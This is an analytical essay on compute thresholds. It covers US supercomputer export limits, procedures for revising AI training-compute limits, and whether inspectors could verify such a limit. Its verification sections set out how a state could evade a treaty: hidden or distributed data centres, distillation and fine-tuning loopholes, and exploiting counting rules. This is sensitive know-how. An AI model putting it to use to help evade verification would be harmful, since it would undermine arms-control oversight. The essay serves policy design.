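While the limit was measured in MTOPS, it doubled about every 13 months on average, but most of the rise came quickly, near the end of that period. In 2000, one set of increases took effect on 14 August, and the president announced the next set 16 days later. Exporters who disliked the current limit had good reason to wait for an increase or lobby for one.

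The United States' allies did not always agree to raise the limit as far as it wanted. In 1993 Washington wanted to raise it to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500. By 2002 countries negotiated such limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that decides by consensus. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that Washington had raised its limit to 190,000 without that consensus, while the other members' limit stayed at 28,000. This gave American exporters an advantage over their competitors, and State Department officials thought it might make agreement on other controls harder.

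The measure also went out of date, because CTP rates one machine at a time and buyers learned to link many ordinary computers into a cluster. In 2006 the government replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which counts trillions of operations per second on long numbers and gives extra weight to vector processors, a design common in supercomputers. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that officials had not documented why they chose a threshold of 0.75 over the other figures they considered. After the change, 28 of the 29 computers that had needed a licence since 2002 no longer needed one.

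The United States has used total processing performance (TPP) to set limits on AI chips since 2023. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the main limit of 4,800. The 2022 version of the rule exempted chips with slower connections to other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower connections for China. The 2023 version removed that exemption.

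### A floor and a ceiling for the limit

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace this bargaining with a test that anyone could repeat. They argued that an export limit makes sense only if some important military problems need very fast computers, hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and governments can control the sale of the computers.

Some computers are so small, cheap and numerous, and sold through so many dealers, that no government can keep track of them. The fastest of these sets the lower bound for a limit, because anything lower burdens honest sellers and stops hardly anyone else. The upper bound is the least powerful computer that is enough for an important military use and that governments can still control. A higher limit would leave computers that are sufficient for that use uncontrolled.

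In mid-1995 the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. For the upper bound, it found one group of military research uses starting at about 7,000 and a group of operational uses, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, starting at about 10,000. That left a usable range of roughly 5,000 to 7,000.

The range left governments a choice of limits. A cautious government could set the limit at the bottom and control everything it was able to. A government could also raise the limit to just below the first important military use without harming security. If many ordinary customers and few military uses lay just above the lower bound, it might even give up control of those uses to allow sales.

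Both bounds change over time. Uncontrollable computers get faster every year, while the computing power needed for a given military problem tends to fall as algorithms and software improve (algorithmic progress). Engineers usually respond by attempting bigger problems, but the old problem can still be solved on the old machine. The study therefore recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year.

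### What happened when the bounds crossed

The study forecast that the usable range would soon disappear. It projected that uncontrollable computers would reach 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put the lower bound above both groups of military uses unless more demanding ones emerged. In January 1996 the government set the civilian limit at 7,000, the top of the range. It set the limit for military buyers at 2,000, which was unenforceable according to the study, and officials later could not explain that choice.

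GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the study for calling computers uncontrollable without evidence, as in its suggestion that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 machines and several thousand. The study also did not assess what countries of concern could do with the computers, because the government did not collect the data. GAO found that these countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The Bureau of Export Administration, which ran the controls, said in 1998 that such machines had become widely available, as the study had predicted.

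Both statements could be true, because American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market abroad. The computers were available largely because Washington allowed their sale. The lower bound therefore depended partly on policy, although the study treated it as a fact about technology.

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They still thought controls were viable, but much weaker than before. They had trouble finding any use that was extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country, and dependent on computers that governments could still control.

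Computer clusters then weakened the controls further. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000.

When the range disappears, a government can either keep a limit it cannot enforce or give up on preventing the military uses the limit was meant to stop. Washington mostly chose the second. Defense Department officials told GAO in 2002 that the 190,000 MTOPS limit had been based on the market and what the administration believed it could control, not on military applications. Computers at or below that level met 98% of the department's own military computing needs. A 2001 report from the Energy Department's nuclear security agency had concluded that even 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's weapon designers.

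Even the market evidence was poor. The president's report to Congress named ten companies that would be selling 190,000-MTOPS servers by early 2002. GAO contacted them and found that only one was. The prediction came from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase, and the Commerce Department had not checked it independently. The law also required the president to assess the military uses of the newly decontrolled computers and their effect on national security, but GAO found that he had not done so adequately.

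The State Department replied that clusters had made control impossible anyway. GAO pointed to a Defense Department analysis that a cluster could not match a single fast machine, and to experts who said clusters were harder to run than to build. GAO had the stronger argument about timing, but the limit could not have stayed near the speeds needed for military uses for long, because by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, speeds that in 1995 had marked the low end of important military uses.

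A limit on AI training must also fit between two converging bounds. The lower bound is the largest run a state could complete without being noticed, and the upper bound is the smallest run that could produce a dangerous model. Suppose a cheating state can hide a cluster of a fixed price. The compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so the lower bound rises about 1.4-fold a year. If the upper bound falls threefold a year, the gap shrinks by a factor of 4.2 each year, and a hundredfold gap closes in just over three years. If the upper bound falls at Patel and Han's slower rate of 1.57-fold a year, the same gap closes in just under six years. Nobody knows how wide the gap is now, or whether there is one. But governments could slow the rise of the lower bound by tracking chips, much as Washington could have kept the computers of 1996 scarcer by selling fewer of them.

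### Who may change the number

The AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that needs no new law or ratification by national parliaments. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the new figure. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time.

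The procedure is fairly quick once it starts, but the Act sets no date for starting it, and a review of more than a year has not produced a new figure. Delay hurts companies whose models are covered only because training runs in general have grown, and it helps developers that can build a very capable model with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Member states can tolerate the delay because they share courts and a parliament, and because the threshold determines who has to do paperwork and testing. The United States and China have no higher body that they would trust to revise a limit for them.

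The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows that a treaty's limits can be tightened quickly. It originally required countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by about the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. They used a procedure called adjustment, which allows a two-thirds majority to decide if the parties cannot reach consensus, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits bind all parties about six months later, including those that voted against them, without ratification.

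Producers without a substitute for CFCs gained from delay, but several of the largest companies had substitutes to sell. Any country with the right instruments could measure the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol required regular scientific assessments. Changes to its limits also had little effect on the balance of military power. A great power would be very unlikely to let a two-thirds vote decide how capable its AI may be, and if only two states had a vote, both would have to agree.

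The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure applies only to chemicals the treaty already lists. Adding hydrofluorocarbons in 2016 took a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty would face the same distinction if capability came to depend on something the treaty didn't count. Lowering a limit on training compute would be an adjustment, but extending the limit to the compute models use to answer questions would be closer to adding a new chemical.

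Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal in full. They expect the thresholds to change during negotiations and afterwards. A director-general could change a threshold for thirty days. After that, the change would need approval from an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, and any member could veto it.

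This arrangement is easier for rivals to trust than the other two, since neither rival can impose a lasting change on the other. But a single objection restores the old limit. Suppose Chinese researchers find a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, and the director-general cuts the limit tenfold to compensate. China can veto the cut and keep the benefit of its discovery. The United States could do the same if its researchers made the discovery, and each country would have a reason to hide such discoveries so that the director-general never acts. Thirty days is short compared with a large training run, so a developer could wait out the temporary cut and then resume. The cut would still allow time for talks, and the other side could learn something about the vetoing government's intentions from the veto.

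| Procedure | Who changes the figure | Who can block the change | What applies if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export limits | the president, after reporting to Congress | Congress, by passing a law | the old figure |
| EU AI Act | the Commission | the Parliament or the Council | the old figure |
| Montreal Protocol | the parties, by a two-thirds vote if necessary | a large enough minority | the old figure |
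| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | the director-general for 30 days, then the council | any council member | the old figure |

If no one acts, the old limit stays in place, but the effect depends on what it restricts. An unchanged export limit became stricter in practice as ordinary computers became fast enough to exceed it, so the industry had to push for each increase. An unchanged ban on large training runs becomes looser as methods improve, because developers can train more capable models with the same amount of compute. A government that wants more capable AI therefore only has to leave the limit alone, while a more cautious government has to win its agreement to each reduction.

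### Restricting research so that the number keeps its meaning

The parties could instead try to stop methods from improving. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted, covering certain machine-learning research at first and perhaps more areas later. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and other sources of information.

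Such a ban would be useful even if it only partly worked. If efficiency triples each year, a fixed limit permits the equivalent of 243 times as much compute after five years. If the ban halved the rate of improvement on a logarithmic scale, to a factor of about 1.73 a year, the figure would be about 16. The parties would then need fewer revisions and have more time to negotiate each one.

The most serious objection is that research is much easier to hide than a large training run. Patel and Han's largest runs took 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 can do in about seven hours at 40% utilisation. A government laboratory could run thousands of such experiments on chips that no inspector would notice. Gains found this way may not carry over to large models, and the limit itself would prevent tests at full scale. These obstacles would slow secret research, but they would not show that it had stopped.

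Forbidden research would also be hard to define. A ban on new algorithms would miss the gains from better data, which Patel and Han found to be larger. A ban that included data work would catch people who clean text for search engines or translation. Researchers who make existing models cheaper to run often make them cheaper to train too, and some safety researchers need to change how models learn.

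States that ban research also have to control what people publish. In 1979, the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Knowledge about training AI models is far more widespread than knowledge of hydrogen bombs was then, and many companies have a commercial use for it.

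Rivals would also find it hard to trust each other's compliance. Interviews and whistleblowers reveal more in a country where employees can safely talk to foreigners and journalists. A government that expected its own compliance to be easier to check than its rival's might see the ban as a one-sided concession, even if both sides kept to it.

### Fixing a timetable or formula in advance

Governments could also agree at the outset on how the limit will change. A treaty might, for example, cut the limit to a third of its previous value every January 1. Everyone would know the limit for any future date, so the schedule itself could be the focal point for expectations. The Montreal Protocol had such a timetable from the start, and its parties later argued about how to speed it up.

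But the negotiators would have to choose the rate, and the estimates differ too much for that. If they choose a factor of 3 per year and the true factor is 1.57, the limit after five years will be about 25 times stricter than they intended. If the true factor is above 3, the limit will be too loose. The side that expects to gain more from AI could find a respectable study to support a slow schedule.

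A formula could adjust the limit using evidence instead of a forecast. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and favoured indexing them to performance, though the main panel did not adopt this view as a finding. The obvious index for AI would be the frontier, as in a rule that covers the 20 most advanced models. Such a rule suits deciding which models to test, but it does not work for a ban, because if everyone complies, the limit itself determines where the frontier is.

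A better index for a ban would measure improvements in training methods directly. Each year, a joint laboratory could train small models with the best methods it knows and record how much compute they need to match a reference model from the year of signing. If they need half as much, the limit would halve. Nobody would have to negotiate the result, but the laboratory would miss methods that developers kept secret, and developers would have a new reason for secrecy because each disclosed improvement would lower their limit. The result would also depend on the choice of test and on how well small runs predict large ones. It also matters who supplies the data. For the American export limits, the president had to assess factors set by law, but the figures on availability came from companies that wanted a higher limit.

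A timetable can lower the limit automatically unless both governments agree to suspend the cut. Its main advantage is that disagreement then makes the rule stricter on paper, and the side that wants larger models has to seek the other's consent. But a schedule that lowers the limit too fast would soon forbid models that everyone considers harmless. A government that could not get the other's consent to relax it might then leave the treaty, as Japan left the naval treaty.

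Any falling limit would also eventually reach the lower bound. If the limit started at 10²⁴ FLOP and fell threefold each year, then after five years a cluster of 16 H100s, the smallest the institute would monitor, could complete a forbidden run in about a week. Lowering the limit further would have little effect unless the parties also monitored smaller clusters, which at some point would include the computers of ordinary businesses and universities.

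## What would make an agreed compute limit verifiable

Inspectors can check whether a state has kept to 10²⁵ FLOP without knowing whether anything dangerous happens at 10²⁵. American seismologists spent years checking a limit of 150 kilotons that nobody had derived from physics. A defender of a negotiated compute limit can therefore argue that it would work as a verification target, provided that:

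- both sides count the same operations
- errors in the count are small beside the gap between what the treaty permits and what it forbids
- a violation that matters is large enough to find
- the limit lies far enough below the dangerous level to cover ignorance of where that level is, and its fall over time
- inspectors find a violation early enough for other governments to respond

### Counting the same operations

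The EU's AI Act counts the compute spent on generating synthetic data, but Erben and colleagues, who advised on the Act, would leave it out. The same generated text can be used to train many models, and an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a text or whether a model wrote it at all.

The difference can be large. The best run with 10²⁴ FLOP trains on about 1.7 trillion tokens. If a model with a trillion parameters wrote all of them, at two operations per parameter for each token, the writing would take

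2 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹² = 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

One government would report 10²⁴ FLOP for the new model and the other would calculate 4.4 × 10²⁴.

Combined models pose a similar problem. If a developer combines ten models into one, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the total could be counted as 10²⁶ (the sum) or 10²⁵ (the largest of the ten). Erben and colleagues recommend counting the largest, for practicality. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way, though they saw no evidence that anyone did. A ban gives developers more reason to try, so counting the sum would be safer.

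In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four ways to get a more capable model without crossing a threshold, with the AI Act and the since-revoked US order in mind.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning of a model that is below the threshold | none, but the extra compute may go uncounted | count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
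| Reusing an older model to teach a new one | up to about tenfold | lower the threshold tenfold, or apply the rule whenever the older model exceeded it |
| Adding untrained parameters to a trained model | 20 to 76% | lower the threshold two- to fivefold |
| Using more compute for each answer | about a hundredfold, and more in mathematics and coding | add the equivalent training compute to the total |

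The 15% cut-off is a convention, and it could work as one if both sides adopted it. It looks like a measured boundary because Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that 14.4% more training compute lowers a model's loss by 2%, the smallest improvement they consider statistically clear. But their calculation ignores the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 2% from its level at 10²⁴ FLOP takes about six times the compute.

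The tenfold saving from reuse is also a rough estimate, since it is based partly on model sizes instead of training compute. Reuse is still the hardest loophole to close. A developer could train a large teacher model, never release it, and sell only a smaller model that learned from it. Under a ban, training the teacher would be a violation, but the older models that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would let people keep could serve as teachers.

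Negotiators can settle all these questions in an annex, and the simplest annex would have few exemptions. Erben and colleagues prefer to measure compute from the hardware, which captures every operation on the chips whatever the training method. But hardware records cannot show which operations belonged to an exempt activity.

### How accurate the count has to be

The parties would have to create their own gap between permitted and forbidden runs by agreeing how far above the limit an estimate of a run's compute must be before they treat it as a breach.

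Estimates of training compute based on hardware and on model size usually agree within a factor of two, but Erben and colleagues would treat only a difference of more than tenfold as evidence that a company had broken the EU's rules. That margin is too wide for a ban, because a run at ten times the limit ends with a third less reducible loss than a run at the limit. A state that used all of a threefold margin would reduce that loss by 18%, which rivals might tolerate if the limit was well below any level of compute they feared was dangerous.

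The bigger difficulty is that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to check them (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. According to estimates that Ansari cites, a purpose-built meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread to enough chips. Ansari argues that the meter would not have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later, as with IAEA safeguards.

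Inspectors could now use a site's electricity bill as a cruder check. An H100 and its supporting equipment draw about one kilowatt, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation uses about 700 megawatt-hours. The bill therefore puts an upper limit on how much computing the site can have done. It does not show what the computing was for, since a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run. Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise false alarms.

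Together, these checks could probably keep the error within a factor of two or three at declared sites that inspectors can enter. They do not cover undeclared sites.

### Finding an undeclared site

A lower limit requires inspectors to find smaller sites. At 40% utilisation, a six-month run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 160 H100s, and one of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 160,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined what reveals a data centre at different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have such equipment, so it stands out in satellite images. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only the same air-cooled units that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have on their roofs. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

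One program searches satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The judgment that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Those estimates assume that the owner does not try to hide the site. If a state does, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. So even a site large enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in under ten months might escape notice.

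A violator does not have to put all its chips in one place either. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated training runs spread over many small sites, each too small to require registration under any current proposal. Within two years, such sites could together exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with about $1.6 million of hardware, 10²⁵ FLOP with about $31 million, and 10²⁶ FLOP with about $3.8 billion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Rahman works, proposed the lowest of these limits.

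Splitting a training run across multiple sites is less of a threat to verification at larger scales because it wastes more compute. In simulation, a split run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model only as good as one trained efficiently at a single site with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the higher figures are extrapolations.

Spreading out also creates more to discover, because the operation needs more chips, purchases and staff than a single data centre would. If each of 100 sites had an independent 1% chance of exposure during the run, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was exposed, and one site may lead inspectors to others. Rahman recommends a chip registry, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and a rule requiring clusters to register based on thresholds for memory as well as speed. Whistleblower programmes get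 a high rating against private violators but a low one against states, whose employees are harder to reach and protect. The registry and inspections get a medium rating against states.

### Accounting for the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of relying on a search for hidden buildings. One reason is that distributed training lets many data centres act as one. Another is the narrow supply chain, in which one company makes the most advanced lithography machines and three make the memory that AI chips need. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.

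Finding a secret stock of chips would be hard. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips with no known owner. If these were all H100s working together, they could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in a month. The untraced chips presumably belong to many owners, but a state that wanted a secret stock would need only a fraction of them.

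Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" for chips at known sites. The data centre keeps a log of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the log, for example by repeating a sample of the recorded work in a data centre that both sides trust. The owner then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

Verifying a compute limit would require very accurate accounts of chip use. A country with a million H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year at 40% utilisation. If inspectors verified 99% of the chip-hours, the remaining 1% could supply 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is an eighth of a 10²⁷ FLOP run but enough for more than a hundred runs of 10²⁴. To exclude a single run of 10²⁴, inspectors would have to verify all but 0.008% of the chip-hours. Accounting for plutonium at large plants poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

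Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, but Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the other methods they describe need years of research first. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty needs most are also the least developed. Ansari also says the supply chain may not stay narrow, because China is investing heavily in making its own advanced chips.

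### The window between detectable and dangerous

An illustrative calculation shows how these limits on detection interact with the level of danger. Suppose that inspectors could miss a hidden site with 10,000 H100s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, in six months it performs

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10⁷ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This site could complete a run that exceeds a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP every three days, but it would need almost eight years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷.

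Whether the undetected runs matter depends on where danger begins, which nobody knows. Suppose it begins at 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. Then nothing the site can train in six months is dangerous yet, and its violations of the lower limit do no harm. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the dangerous level comes down to what the site can do in

log(10²⁷ / 6.3 × 10²⁵) / log 3 ≈ 2.5 years

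If it falls tenfold a year, this takes about 1.2 years. The next table varies the size of the hidden site, the length of the run and the rate of decline. The slowest rate is Patel and Han's estimate.

| Hidden site and length of run | Compute | Window at 1.57-fold a year | At threefold | At tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s, six months | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 11 years | 4.6 years | 2.2 years |
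| 10,000 H100s, six months | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 10,000 H100s, two years | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.1 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |
| 100,000 H100s, six months | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 year | 5 months | 2 months |

With a hidden site of 100,000 chips and a threefold rate, the window closes before the site finishes its first six-month run. The table also assumes that the hidden hardware stays the same. If the computing capacity of a site of the same size grew 1.4-fold each year, the 2.5 years would shrink to 1.9.

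The windows depend as much on the starting point as on the rate. If danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁷, every window in the threefold column shortens by 2.1 years. That leaves five months for the site with 10,000 chips and no time for the two larger runs. If danger begins at 10²⁵ FLOP, a site with 10,000 chips could already train a dangerous model.

Negotiators who wanted a margin for all this could work backwards from a guess, such as 10²⁷ FLOP. To stay safe for five years at a threefold annual rate, the limit would have to be about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4 × 10²³ to allow for a tenfold error in the guess. Lowering the limit also makes a breach harder for inspectors to find. A hidden site would need only about 65 H100s to complete a run of 4 × 10²³ FLOP in six months, and Koopmanschap and Barten found nothing distinctive about the outside of such a small site.

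### Time to respond

A trained model, unlike diverted plutonium, is ready to use at once, so most of the warning has to come during training. A hidden site that needs six months for a dangerous run gives at most six months' warning, and ten times as many chips would cut that to 18 days.

Suppose that inspectors have a 10% chance each month of learning about a hidden site. They have a 47% chance of learning about it before a six-month run ends, but only a 27% chance of learning about it with at least three months left. A smaller site is harder to spot but must run for longer. If the monthly chance stayed at 10%, inspectors would have a 92% chance of discovering a two-year run before it ended. Rahman notes that a violator has to weigh these risks, since a faster run needs more chips and more places to put them, while a slower one gives whistleblowers more time.

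Koopmanschap and Barten address detection but leave the response to others. They regard cutting the power to a monitored site as a reliable last resort. A hidden site is on the territory of the state that built it, so rival states would have to persuade or coerce that state to stop, or resume their own training, which would also take months.

A wide margin between the limit and the dangerous level gives governments more time to respond to a violation. If the first forbidden run is still far from dangerous, they can spend a year arguing about the evidence. If the limit is close to the dangerous level, or already above it, they have to find the run and stop it before it finishes.

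### What a physical constant would have supplied

Suppose that a mathematician proved tomorrow that no model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP could be dangerous, whatever the method. This would be the nearest thing to a critical mass for AI. It would provide the safety margin and rather little else:

| What verification needs | Would the proof supply it? | The same problem with plutonium |
|---|---|---|
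| Agreement on what to count | partly, since the proof would have to define which operations it covers | the IAEA had to decide which grades of plutonium count |
| A small counting error | no | errors of about 1% at large plants |
| Violations large enough to find | no, though inspectors would know which sites they could ignore | secret reactors |
| A margin below danger | yes | critical mass helps, but experts still disagree about the bomb-maker's skill |
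| Time to respond | no | seven to ten days to make weapon parts from metal, against a detection goal of one month |

Nuclear inspectors have faced most of these problems too, and have only partly solved them even with a physical constant. The lack of a constant for AI is therefore a poor reason to think that inspectors could not verify a compute limit.

A critic can reply that everything else in the table is pointless without the margin. States could spend billions on chip registries and inspections, confirm that nobody had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and then discover that somebody had trained a dangerous model with 10²⁵. The inspections would have verified compliance with a limit that had no security value. They might even do harm if governments trusted the result and neglected other precautions.

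The critic is right that accurate inspection cannot make up for a badly chosen limit. But a limit can have some value even if nobody knows exactly where danger begins. Experience with existing models gives some support to a limit near 10²⁴ FLOP, which would also prevent the much larger runs whose results are hardest to predict. The chip registry would remain useful if the parties later agreed on a lower figure. These points support a low limit much better than a high one, but inspectors would struggle to enforce a low limit.

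The parties could permit runs up to 10²⁴ FLOP and concentrate their searches on hidden sites that could reach 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, accepting that they would miss some smaller violations. The IAEA similarly aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium and may miss the loss of 2 kg. For AI, this would be safe only as long as no run between 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could produce a dangerous model, and inspectors cannot establish that by examining chips or data centres.
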